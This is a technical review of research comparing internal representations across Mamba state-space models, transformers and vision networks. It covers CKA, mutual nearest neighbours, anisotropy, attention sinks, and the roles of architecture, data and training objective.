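Mutual k-NN measures how much an input's nearest neighbours overlap between two models, and these neighbours can differ even when the models have the same features. For example, both models could have features for cooking and for question marks. A question about soup would lie near a soup recipe in a model that represents cooking much more strongly, but near a question about trains in one that represents question marks more strongly.

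Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared Mamba-1.4B with four transformers: Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. They averaged each model's token vectors for each of 160 short texts and counted how often two models agreed on a text's nearest neighbour. Chance agreement is about 0.6%. At the final layer, pairs of transformers agreed on 39% of texts, and pairs that included Mamba agreed on 23%. With a second set of texts, the figures were 47% and 31%.

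At the final layer, the four pairs that included Mamba were the weakest of the ten in both sets. One of them was Mamba and Pythia, which were trained on the same corpus, whereas the four transformers came from different organisations. Sharing an architecture therefore seems to have mattered more for neighbours at this layer than sharing a corpus. Three quarters of the way through the networks, however, the gap between pairs with Mamba and pairs of transformers was at most 0.014.

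Gabriel and colleagues trace the final gap to the last layer, where three of the transformers rearrange their representations in a similar direction and Mamba does not, but they don't know why. Averaging over tokens may also put Mamba at a disadvantage, since its last token separated the types of text better than the average did. The study is small and lacks a seed baseline because it has no second copy of any model. A linear map fitted between Mamba and SmolLM2 picked out the right held-out text 97% of the time, the best result for any pair. Mamba has much of the same information as the transformers but arranges it differently near the output, which fits with the SAE results.

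### Most of each layer's work happens within tokens

Transformers and Mamba also have a lot in common besides moving information between tokens. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, estimated how much of each layer's work could be done on each token separately. The study covered five transformers, four of them Pythias, and two Mambas. It splits the step from one layer to the next into two parts:

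$$h_{\ell+1}=T(h_\ell)+r(h_\ell).$$

To find $T$ for a token, Yoo took the 64 tokens with the most similar vectors at that layer and fitted a simple map from their vectors to the ones in the next layer. The remainder $r$ is whatever the map did not predict. In both families, the change $T$ predicted pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the actual change. For many tokens, the remainder pointed more than 60 degrees away from the predicted change.

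$T$ cannot be attention between tokens, because its only input is the token's own vector. If "bank" has the same vector at layer 5 in two sentences whose other words differ, $T$ must return the same result for both. Attention would generally return different results, since it averages over the other words. $T$ can still imitate attention when the context is predictable. If "York" nearly always follows "New", attention adds nearly the same information from "New" each time, and $T$ can learn to add it from the vector for "York" alone. The token's vector also contains context from earlier layers.

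The remainder affects the model's predictions. Yoo replaced a layer's true output with $T$'s prediction, ran the rest of the network, and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. They generally changed more for tokens where $T$ had a larger error. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in the Pythias, 0.61 in the smaller Mamba and 0.87 in the larger one, but only 0.32 in the transformer DistilGPT2. A large change to a vector within a layer can therefore affect the prediction much less than a smaller change in another direction.

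Some of this remainder is processing within a token that the simple map couldn't capture, so it shouldn't be equated with attention, as Yoo also warns. When Yoo used a small neural network for $T$, still with one token as its only input, the change in output for the worst-fitted cases fell by about two thirds. If most of a layer's effect on the vectors is tokenwise, that would help explain why replacing attention with an SSM changes so few features. A score that compares whole vectors could also be high even if the two models use context differently.

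### Is Mamba really free of attention?

All these comparisons assume that Mamba lacks attention, which depends on what counts as attention. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, argue that Mamba contains an implicit form of it. Their argument starts from the recurrence. If the state is zero at the start, the first three states are

$$\begin{aligned}h_1&=B_1x_1\\h_2&=A_2B_1x_1+B_2x_2\\h_3&=A_3A_2B_1x_1+A_3B_2x_2+B_3x_3.\end{aligned}$$

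Multiplying each state by its $C_t$ gives the outputs, which we can write as a matrix times the inputs:

$$\begin{bmatrix}y_1\\y_2\\y_3\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}C_1B_1&0&0\\C_2A_2B_1&C_2B_2&0\\C_3A_3A_2B_1&C_3A_3B_2&C_3B_3\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\end{bmatrix}.$$

In general, the weight of token $j$ in the output for token $i$ is

$$M_{ij}=C_i\,(A_iA_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j\quad\text{for } j\le i,$$

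and zero for later tokens. This is the same layout as the attention matrix of a transformer that generates text. $C_i$ plays the part of the query and $B_j$ that of the key. In the example with three gates, if $C_3$ is 1, the last row of the matrix is 0.405, 0.05 and 0.5.

Unlike softmax weights, though, Mamba's weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. They also depend on the tokens in between, through the product of the $A$s. If the second token's gate were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the last row would become 0.09, 0.4 and 0.5, and the first token's weight would fall from 81% of the third token's to 18%. In a softmax attention layer, that ratio depends only on the third token's query and the first and third tokens' keys, so changing the second token's vector would not affect it.

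For Mamba-2, Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write the whole operation as

$$Y=(L\circ QK^{\top})\,V,$$

where $L$ holds the decay between each pair of tokens and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. This is attention with the softmax removed and the decay added. Despite the paper's title, a footnote concedes that the connection covers only "certain flavors of attention".

Mamba's hidden matrix also doesn't give each original token's contribution on its own, because the recurrence receives its input only after the short convolution and a nonlinear function, as Pitorro and Treviso (2025) point out in *LATIM*. This matters for induction because the convolution joins "Harry" to "Potter". The convolution's weights are the same for every text, so it is not attention in any usual sense.

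### What these comparisons can test

Attention in the narrow sense means softmax attention, which Pythia and other standard transformers use. In the broad sense, it means any way of mixing tokens with weights that depend on the input. Mamba has attention only in the broad sense. Ali and colleagues prove that earlier SSMs such as S4 don't have attention in either sense, because they mix tokens with fixed weights, as a convolution does.

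Comparing Pythia with Mamba can therefore test only the narrow sense. The results are strong evidence that a language model can learn most of the features that SAEs find in Pythia without softmax attention. They don't show whether models need input-dependent mixing to learn those features, because Pythia and Mamba both have it.

RWKV comes slightly closer to a test of the broad sense. Gu and Dao describe its main recurrence as time-invariant, so how fast it forgets doesn't depend on the text. But *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the hidden-attention view to RWKV.

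A proper test would need a language model that mixes tokens only with fixed weights, and it may be hard to make such a model perform well enough for a fair comparison. Gu and Dao trained small networks to copy certain tokens from a sequence in which the spacing between them varied. A Mamba block with selection reached 99.8% accuracy, but the same block with S4's fixed mixing reached 56.4%. If a language model with fixed mixing had different features from Pythia's, its weaker performance could be the reason.

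## What does attention do to the shape of the representation space?

Analyses with sparse autoencoders find that Pythia and Mamba learn mostly the same features, but models with the same features can arrange their representations in very different shapes. One model's representations might form a thin cigar, with nearly all the variation along one direction (an extreme case of anisotropy), while another's might be closer to a ball. If attention produces this extreme anisotropy, CKA could make transformers look more alike than they are, because it depends mostly on the directions of largest variance.

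### Cigars and balls

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, with two SSMs of matching size, Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B. They ran about 500,000 tokens of educational web text through each model and measured the residual stream after every layer. One measure was the share of variance in the first principal component. Another was IsoScore, which is 1 if the representations vary equally in all available directions. The third was effective rank,

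$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the cloud of points extends in each direction.

A cloud that extends equally far in ten directions has an effective rank of 10. If it extends ten times as far in one direction as in each of the other nine, that direction holds 92% of the variance, but the effective rank is still 5.7. A single long direction therefore affects the first measure much more than the third.

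The transformers had much lower IsoScores than the SSMs and much more of their variance in the first component, regardless of size. The SSMs also had higher effective rank in all but the final layers.

The difference in effective rank does not hold generally, however. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank within single inputs of 2,000 tokens for six transformers, nine SSMs and related recurrent models, and six hybrids. The highest effective rank in any layer, as a fraction of the maximum possible, averaged 0.476 for transformers and 0.493 for the recurrent models. Mamba-1.4B had a higher value than Pythia-1.4B (0.558 versus 0.470), but the transformer Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.576, higher than eight of the nine recurrent models. So transformer representations may extend unusually far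 in one direction without using fewer directions than those of recurrent models.

### Inside a hybrid model

Pythia and Mamba differ in more than attention. Mamba has twice as many layers, for example, and no separate feed-forward networks. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore also studied Jamba2, a hybrid with three billion parameters that interleaves attention layers with Mamba layers. Both kinds of layer share a residual stream, training run, corpus, objective and tokenizer, so none of these can explain why the representations change in opposite ways at attention and Mamba layers.

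In Jamba2, the first component's share of the variance rose and the effective rank fell at each attention layer. Both changes gradually reversed over the Mamba layers that followed. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take this as strong evidence that attention is the main cause of the concentration of variance.

The paper also reports that IsoScore rose at the attention layers, which would mean the variance became more even. That conflicts with the other two measures, with the low IsoScores of the pure transformers, and with the paper's own conclusion that attention layers push Jamba2 towards a transformer-like shape. The reported rise is probably a mistake, so the argument is safer if it relies only on the other two measures.

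Jamba2 is also a single model whose layers were trained together, so its Mamba layers may have learned to undo the effects of its attention layers. A stronger test would retrain the model with its attention layers in different positions.

In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how the position of an attention layer affects a related phenomenon, massive activations. These are a few entries, in the vectors of a few tokens, that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. They trained 24-layer models in which one layer used softmax attention and the others used Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size state as Mamba does. They placed the attention layer early, in the middle or late, and kept everything else the same. The massive activations peaked immediately before the attention layer in every case.

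Massive activations also lasted longer when attention was more frequent. In larger Gated DeltaNet hybrids, activations in the layers between two peaks averaged about 18% of the peak value when one layer in 12 used softmax attention, and 78% when one in three did. In ordinary transformers, where every layer has attention, massive activations persist through most of the middle layers.

This is good causal evidence that softmax attention shapes the residual stream, but it doesn't fully explain the Jamba2 result. Su and colleagues found the peak before the attention layer, whereas in Jamba2 the concentration of variance rose after it. Either Jamba2 differs from the hybrids they studied, or attention also concentrates variance in some other way.

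### One token can stretch the whole cloud

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so an attention head cannot set them all to zero. It can still produce an output near zero by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first token of the text.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that sinks appear in the same layers where the first token's vector becomes enormous. They also proved that one enormous vector is enough to make a text's representations anisotropic. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then a single direction accounts for at least

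$$\frac{M}{M+R}$$

of the total. If the first of 512 tokens has length 1,000 and the others have length 10, $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 51,100, so the share is at least 95%.

This may affect Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's global result. Their 500,000 tokens came from 1,500 texts, so only 0.3% were first tokens, but their description of the method doesn't mention removing them. With the lengths above and nearly the same vector for every first token, that 0.3% would put about 97% of the variance in the first component. The cigar could then be a ball of ordinary tokens plus a small, distant cluster of first tokens.

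First tokens probably don't explain the whole difference in spread between Mamba and Pythia. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also plotted representations from factual sentences, taken at the token that completes the fact, and Mamba's were again more spread out. That token would rarely come first in its sentence.

Attention doesn't produce the enormous vector alone. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token, the enormous vector, the compression and the sinks all disappeared. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations and sinks occur together in models that normalise vectors before each attention or feed-forward step, but no longer do so when that design changes.

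Softmax attention seems to make a sink useful, and training then builds one from whatever components are available. This would explain why adding a gate to the attention output greatly reduced the massive activations in Su and colleagues' hybrids, though it did not eliminate them. The gate gives the network another way to silence a head.

### The dispute over anisotropy

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, made the broadest case that attention itself causes anisotropy. Earlier researchers had attributed anisotropy to rare words, whose vectors training pushes in a common direction. If that were the whole explanation, models that read characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of representations and found that these models were anisotropic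 too. So were most transformers for speech and images, but most convolutional vision networks were not.

The comparison has exceptions on both sides. MiT, a vision transformer, had nearly isotropic representations, and the standard ViT had low average similarity in every layer. ResNet-50, which has no attention, was anisotropic. CvT, one of the isotropic networks classed as convolutional, is a vision transformer with added convolutions, so it counts against the claim.

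Godey and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. During the training of BERT models, the average query and the average key of a head came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became more focused. We can see how this might work by splitting each query and key into an average and a deviation:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=(\bar q+\delta q_i)\cdot\bar k+(\bar q+\delta q_i)\cdot\delta k_j.$$

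The first term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. For example, scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A shift in the keys alone therefore doesn't focus attention, but a large average query does, because it magnifies the differences between keys in the second term. The effect is the same for every token, so all tokens attend to the same few positions, as with an attention sink.

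Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they haven't shown that focused attention requires anisotropy. Machina and Mercer took the opposite side in *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers* (2024). Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite its finding that Pythia models are less anisotropic than other transformers, but found that Pythia was still much more anisotropic than the SSMs. Since Mamba is usually compared with Pythia, other transformers might differ from Mamba even more.

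The two sides also don't always measure the same thing. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because both lie far from the origin in nearly the same direction. Subtracting their mean leaves them pointing in opposite directions. CKA centres representations in this way, so a shift shared by all of them cannot raise it. Much of Godey and colleagues' evidence concerns this kind of shift, whereas a large first principal component remains after centring.

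*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that some conclusions in this literature depend on brittle measures. It also suggests that the syntax of language may cause part of the anisotropy, and that concentrating representations along a few directions may help large models generalise.

To separate the effect of architecture from that of learning, Hoang and colleagues replaced the main weights of their models with random ones, using three standard methods. The average effective rank at the output was between 0.07 and 0.23 for transformers and between 0.65 and 0.71 for recurrent models, which fits the theory that repeated attention makes tokens alike. With trained weights, however, transformers had the higher average, at 0.42 compared with 0.27 for recurrent models. The transformer architecture creates a strong initial tendency toward low effective rank, but training can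 overcome it. It is therefore too strong to call anisotropy "inherent", even if attention makes it likely in language models.

### How a long direction changes CKA

Suppose we compare three models on eight sentences, one for each combination of topic (dogs or trains), form (question or statement) and tense (past or present).

Models A and B place questions at +3 and statements at −3 on their first axis. Model A places dogs at +1 and trains at −1 on its second axis, while model B places the past tense at +1 and the present at −1. Model C has an axis for each of these three properties, all running from −1 to +1.

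The three properties are independent of one another in these sentences, so every cross-term in CKA is zero. For models A and B, only the shared axis counts in the numerator:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{3^4}{3^4+1^4}=\frac{81}{82}\approx0.99.$$

If the shared axis ran only from −1 to +1, the result would be 0.5. Whitening has the same effect, because it rescales a model's representations so that all directions have equal variance.

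| Models | Properties in common | CKA | CKA after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Question or statement | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| A and C | Question or statement, topic | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Models A and B score as almost identical, even though A ignores tense and B ignores topic. Their nearest neighbours never match. For a past-tense question about dogs, the nearest neighbour in model A is the present-tense question about dogs, and in model B it is the past-tense question about trains. Model C represents everything that model A does, but its similarity score with A is much lower because the two models spread their variance differently.

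Attention could have this effect on real models, making transformers resemble one another by CKA and differ from SSMs. But a similar shape is not enough, because the long direction has to separate the same inputs in both transformers. If model A's long axis were topic and model B's were tense, with the question axis running only from −1 to +1, their CKA would be 1/82, or about 0.01.

The first token could provide a shared contrast, since many transformers treat it differently from other tokens. Many studies average a text's token vectors before comparing models. If the first token's vector has length 1,000, it contributes a vector of length 100 to the average of a ten-token caption and one of length 50 to that of a 20-token caption. Two transformers' representations of captions could then appear similar because both reflect caption length. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values, which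 should reduce this problem.

Anisotropy is a less promising explanation for similarity between vision and language models, because the standard ViT in Godey and colleagues' study was only weakly anisotropic.

### Facts and neighbours

The long direction in transformers doesn't seem to hold more factual knowledge than the others. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained simple classifiers to identify facts, such as a person's occupation, from a model's representations. Removing the largest principal components reduced accuracy by similar amounts in transformers and SSMs. Limiting the classifiers to a few dimensions also affected both similarly.

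They then compressed individual representations into fewer numbers, reconstructed them, and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. The predictions changed by similar amounts in Pythia and Mamba at corresponding depths, except that Mamba's last layer was much more sensitive.

The classifier results are less informative than they seem. The classifier had to predict the object of a fact, such as "sitcom", from the representation at the last token of that word. Both models receive the same token at that position, so the classifier could predict the object from token identity alone.

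The same problem affects Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's comparison of how the models arrange related facts. They computed CKA separately for sentences expressing the same relation, such as a country's official language. Without whitening, the best matches between Pythia and Mamba layers averaged 0.78 within relations and 0.52 for general text. But if the fact ends with "English" in many of the sentences and "French" in many others, the two models' representations can match simply because both models group identical words.

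The gap between relations and general text remained after whitening, but whitening also raises the score expected by chance because more directions contribute to it. Fully whitened noise with 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.67 on 1,000 inputs and 0.17 on 10,000. A comparison using fewer inputs for each relation than for general text would therefore favour the relations. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that their scores varied little between random samples, but this doesn't rule out such a bias.

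Mutual k-NN avoids the bias from dimensionality. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz applied it to 10,000 tokens with $k=10$, which gives a chance overlap of about 0.001. They found high overlap between transformers and SSMs at similar relative depths, for both the Pythia–Mamba and Falcon–FalconMamba pairs.

Repeated tokens can also raise this score. If a word occurs 11 times in the sample and each model places its copies together, every copy has the same ten neighbours in both models and scores 1, even if neither model has used the context. If the word occurs 401 times and each copy's ten neighbours are drawn at random from the other copies, the overlap is only 0.025 on average. The score therefore depends heavily on how often words recur in the sample, and a comparison restricted to different words would be a better test of shared meaning.

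Pythia's saved checkpoints show when the agreement develops. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, Pythia was as similar to the finished Mamba as it was to its own final version. Its IsoScore and first component settled only after about 25% of training. Its effective rank rose and later fell. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports a similar rise and fall, after an initial collapse, in Pythia and OLMo, another family of transformers.

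The models' neighbourhoods therefore matched well before Pythia's overall shape had settled, and they kept matching even though Mamba never developed the same long direction. So this local agreement doesn't require the anisotropy that attention seems to encourage.

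## How much do training data and objectives explain, compared with architecture?

Pythia and Mamba share a training corpus and an objective, and either could account for much of their local agreement. Measuring what data and objectives contribute requires pairs of models that differ only in these.

### Same architecture, different data

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained many pairs of models, using the same architecture for both models in each pair. The pairs were ResNet-18 image classifiers, variational autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it), or small GPT-style transformers trained on text such as Shakespeare or simple stories. The researchers compared the trained models mainly by centered kernel alignment (CKA).

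In one set of experiments, two models learned the same task and shared a fraction $\alpha$ of their training examples. With $\alpha=0.5$, two cat-and-dog classifiers would share half of their cat pictures and half of their dog pictures. Similarity between the models generally rose with $\alpha$, with a few exceptions among the autoencoders. It rose in transformers and also in ResNets, which have no attention.

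Large language models train on overlapping scrapes of the web, so some of the similarity between their representations may come from having processed the same pages. Shared data would explain that part of the similarity without the PRH or any appeal to architecture.

Li, Vu and colleagues then varied how many image classes or text collections the two models had in common. For example, one model might learn cats, dogs and ships while the other learned cats, dogs and trucks. More overlap now meant both more shared data and a more similar task. Similarity usually rose with overlap again, but it fell for ResNets trained on two of the image collections, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, when the test pictures came from familiar classes.

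The researchers attribute the fall in CKA to features that spread over a wider range when overlap is high. That can't be the whole explanation, because stretching a representation evenly leaves CKA unchanged. A more likely cause is that the test used the classes both models had learned, so it covered more classes when the overlap was larger. Two models have more room to disagree about how to separate many classes than a few.

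### Same images, different labels

Li, Vu and colleagues built the ColorShapeDigit800K dataset to vary the task alone. Each image combines one of eight shapes, one of ten digits and one of ten colours. Both models in a pair are trained on the same images, and only the labels differ.

| Task overlap | What each model learns to name | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shape for one model, digit for the other | 8 and 10 |
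| Partial | Two attributes each, with one in common | 80 or 100 each |
| Full | Shape, digit and colour for both | 800 each |

For an image with a triangle, a 7 and the colour red, the correct answer is "triangle" for one model and "7" for the other if their tasks don't overlap. If the tasks overlap fully, the correct answer is "triangle, 7, red" for both.

CKA rose with task overlap even though the images never changed. Average accuracy was above 98% at every level of overlap, so weak models can't explain the low scores. This is good evidence that what a network has to predict affects how it represents its inputs, at least in a ResNet-18.

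The experiment is weaker evidence about task overlap itself, because the number of classes rises with the overlap. A network that names only shapes can discard the digit and the colour, while one that names all 800 combinations has to keep all three. If two networks were both trained to name only shapes, their tasks would overlap fully with just eight classes, but the experiment includes no such pair. Some of the rise in similarity between the networks may therefore come from more demanding labels, which Huh and colleagues would call task generality.

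### What the mutual information figures measure

Li, Vu and colleagues summarise their results by the mutual information between overlap and CKA. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both increased together. For overlap levels $a$ and similarity scores $s$, mutual information is

$$I(A;S)=\sum_a p(a)\int p(s\mid a)\,\ln\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}\,ds.$$

It is zero if the scores have the same distribution at every level of overlap, and it grows as the scores reveal more about which level produced them.

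Mutual information measures how reliably overlap predicts similarity, not how much overlap changes it, so the higher values for task than for data don't establish that task has the larger effect. Suppose CKA is always 0.50 with no overlap and always 0.51 with full overlap. If the two cases are equally common, the mutual information is 0.69, the highest possible value for two levels of overlap. Now suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 with no overlap and from 0.5 to 0.9 with full overlap. The average effect is 20 times as large, but the mutual information is only 0.35. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, so cases where overlap lowers similarity can raise it.

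The three figures also come from different experiments. The task-overlap figure comes from ResNet-18s and a single artificial dataset, while the other two are averages over classifiers, autoencoders and language models. The researchers tested three levels of task overlap but varied data overlap along a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of levels affects how high mutual information can be.

None of the three can be compared with an effect of attention, because both models in every pair had the same architecture. Li, Vu and colleagues chose this to avoid another confounder. Their results do show that similarity can still vary with data and task when models share an architecture.

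### Sixty-four published vision models

Ranking architecture against the other factors requires models that differ in architecture too, and the easiest way to get them is to use published models. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, grouping the models by training objective, architecture, training data and size.

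Their main measure is how consistent similarity is across datasets. Similarity is consistent when, for example, models A and B are more alike than A and C on both photographs of pets and satellite images. They computed CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

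The training objective made the clearest difference. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn without labels, carried over best from one dataset to another, while those between supervised classifiers and models trained on images with text carried over worst. Size mattered less. Transformers and convolutional networks did not differ significantly, although comparisons between the two were slightly less consistent than comparisons within either group. Ciernik and colleagues plot the distribution of correlations for each group but don't give a single effect size per factor, so they don't quantify how much more the objective mattered.

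Consistency is also different from similarity, since two models could have a similarity of 0.2 on every dataset and be perfectly consistent. Ciernik and colleagues report that image–text models were the most similar to each other, regardless of architecture or training data. When they mapped the models by similarity, the models clustered by objective, but not obviously by architecture or size.

Two further results fit poorly with the PRH. On ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, many pairs of strong models had dissimilar representations. Strong models were reliably similar only on narrower datasets, such as pictures of flowers. The researchers also compared four convolutional designs, each trained once on ImageNet and once on scenes alone. The scene-trained models had more consistent similarities. Huh and colleagues expect more varied data to leave fewer workable representations, but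 testing this directly would require measuring how similar the representations are, rather than how consistent their similarities are.

### What published models cannot separate

Comparing whichever models researchers have released is a poor substitute for an experiment. The models listed in Ciernik and colleagues' appendix break down as follows.

| | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
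| All models | 24 | 40 |
| Supervised classification | 13 | 17 |
| Self-supervised | 9 | 11 |
| Images with text | 2 | 12 |
| Trained only on ImageNet-1k | 22 | 15 |
| More than 200 million parameters | 0 | 18 |

The two columns compare attention with convolution, but also web-scale data with ImageNet-1k, and large models with small ones. The VGG and ResNet designs are also older, dating from 2015 and 2016, while the transformers are from the 2020s, when training methods had changed. Similar differences confound comparisons among the 78 vision models in Huh and colleagues' study.

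Confounding can hide an effect of architecture as well as create one. If attention made transformers more alike while their more varied training data made them less alike, the two effects could cancel out, and architecture would seem not to matter. The finding that image–text models are alike regardless of architecture also depends heavily on two networks, because only two of the 14 models are convolutional.

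Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are more common in some objective groups than in others, and add a more controlled check. They compared each of six models, a ResNet-50 and a large ViT for each of the three kinds of objective, with the wider groups. The pattern by objective persisted for both architectures, so it is unlikely to be only a side effect of the uneven mix of architectures. The check is less informative about attention, because the large ViT has about 12 times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, and the self-supervised ViT also learned from a much larger set of images than the self-supervised ResNet-50.

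Li, Ma and colleagues come closer to holding the objective fixed in their world models. Early in training, predictors with different image encoders were usually less similar to each other than the encoders were. Predictors with ViT encoders then often became more similar, as we would expect if the shared task made them converge. The gap between the ViT predictors and the predictor with a ResNet encoder persisted when the researchers used other reference models or trained for longer, but neither check removes the confounders in that comparison.

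### Inside vision transformers and convolutional networks

If attention matters, networks that use it should process an image differently from layer to layer than networks that don't. In the classic comparison, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues trained ViTs and ResNets on the same 300 million images and used CKA to compare every layer of one with every layer of the other.

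The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the ResNet's upper half resembled about the next third. The last third of the ViT was less similar to any part of the ResNet. The ViT seemed to reach comparable representations in fewer layers, then form different ones.

Attention's longer reach explains part of the difference between ViT and ResNet features. Some heads in a ViT's first layers draw on the whole image, while others stay as local as a convolution. Raghu and colleagues compared the heads' separate outputs with a ResNet's early layers. The local heads produced the features most similar to the ResNet's, and similarity fell steadily as the heads reached farther. Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, trained both kinds of network from scratch and also linked architecture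 to the scale of the features a network learns.

What attention heads learn depends on the training data. When Raghu and colleagues trained their two largest ViTs on ImageNet alone, the early heads did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse. A convolutional network has locality built in, whereas a large ViT has to learn it from many examples. Architecture and data therefore interact, so there may be no fixed share of representational similarity due to each.

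Other parts of the ViT also contribute to the differences. Its layers are unusually similar to one another, largely because of residual connections. In ViTs trained without these connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. How a model produces its answer also matters. The standard ViT collects information in a special classification token, while a ResNet averages over all positions. In the last layers of the standard ViT, each token still matches its own part of the picture. Retraining the ViT with averaging made this match much less clear, as in a ResNet, even though the model still had attention.

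An MLP-Mixer divides an image into patches, as a ViT does, but it has no attention. It moves information between patches with learned weights that are the same for every image. In an appendix, Raghu and colleagues report that the MLP-Mixer was more like a ViT than like a ResNet, though they call the result preliminary. The result suggests that some of what looks like an effect of attention comes from dividing the image into patches, or from combining information across the whole image in every layer.

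Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found that similarities between models can follow the training objective rather than the division between attention and convolution. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with three transformers: a supervised ViT, DINOv2, and iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel. For each image, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours shared a simple visual property with it, such as warm colours or a rough texture. In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of these neighbours did, compared with 15% of random neighbours.

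In the later layers, this share fell sharply in the supervised ViT and in ConvNeXt, but remained high in DINOv2 and iGPT. So the two classifiers, one with attention and one without, discarded simple visual detail, while the other two transformers kept it. Architecture did match how smoothly representations changed from layer to layer, with smooth changes in all three transformers and erratic ones in ConvNeXt. These are again published models that differ in size and data, and because ConvNeXt is the only convolutional network among the four, the difference in smoothness may be specific to it.

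### Holding the training images fixed

Larger studies have since compared architectures among models trained on the same data. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 162 models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each model, they computed how similar its representations of 22,248 object photographs are to one another, then broke the table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Some dimensions group pictures by concept, such as animals or food, and others by colour or texture. A dimension's universality is how closely it matches its counterparts in the other models on average, corrected for chance.

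The researchers then chose subsets of models that differ mainly in one respect. The effect size $\omega^2$ estimates how much of the variation in universality that difference explains.

| What varies | Models | What stays the same | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers, 3 hybrids | ImageNet-1k classification | $\omega^2=0.07$, not significant |
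| Task | 23 ResNet-50s | Architecture and images | $\omega^2=0.60$, significant |
| Use of captions in training | 9 ViTs | Dataset | $\omega^2=0.38$, not significant |
| Amount of data | 6 models trained on ImageNet-1k, 6 on ImageNet-21k | Architecture family | None detected |

The effect was 0.60 for task and 0.07 for architecture, but the two figures cover very different ranges. The tasks run from removing noise to recognising objects, whereas all 64 models in the architecture comparison are competent classifiers of the same images. A set of more similar tasks would have given a smaller effect. The estimate for architecture is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.29. Its p-value is 0.33 after correction for multiple comparisons and would be about 0.07 without it.

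Universality could also miss the kind of effect attention might have. Imagine two transformers and two convolutional networks, with a similarity of 0.8 within each type and 0.4 between types. Every model's average similarity to the other three is 0.53. Architecture accounts for all the differences between pairs but does not affect the averages. The real collection is less balanced, with 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, so if models were much more similar to others of their own type, the convolutional networks should have higher universality. They show no clear advantage, which is some evidence against a large effect but does not directly measure whether transformers resemble one another.

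Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, did compare pairs. They used 35 models, all trained on ImageNet-1k, and sorted them into families by architecture and training method, such as supervised transformers or self-supervised convolutional networks. They then measured how well similarity scores separate pairs within a family from pairs across families:

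$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}.$$

For CKA, $d'$ was 3.91, so models from the same family were nearly four standard deviations more alike than models from different families. Since all the models learned from the same images, differences in training data can't explain the gap.

The figure doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because two families can differ only in training method. CKA, for example, reliably separated supervised from self-supervised convolutional networks. A high $d'$ can also occur when the families differ only slightly. If similarity averaged 0.90 within families and 0.86 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both cases, $d'$ would be 4.

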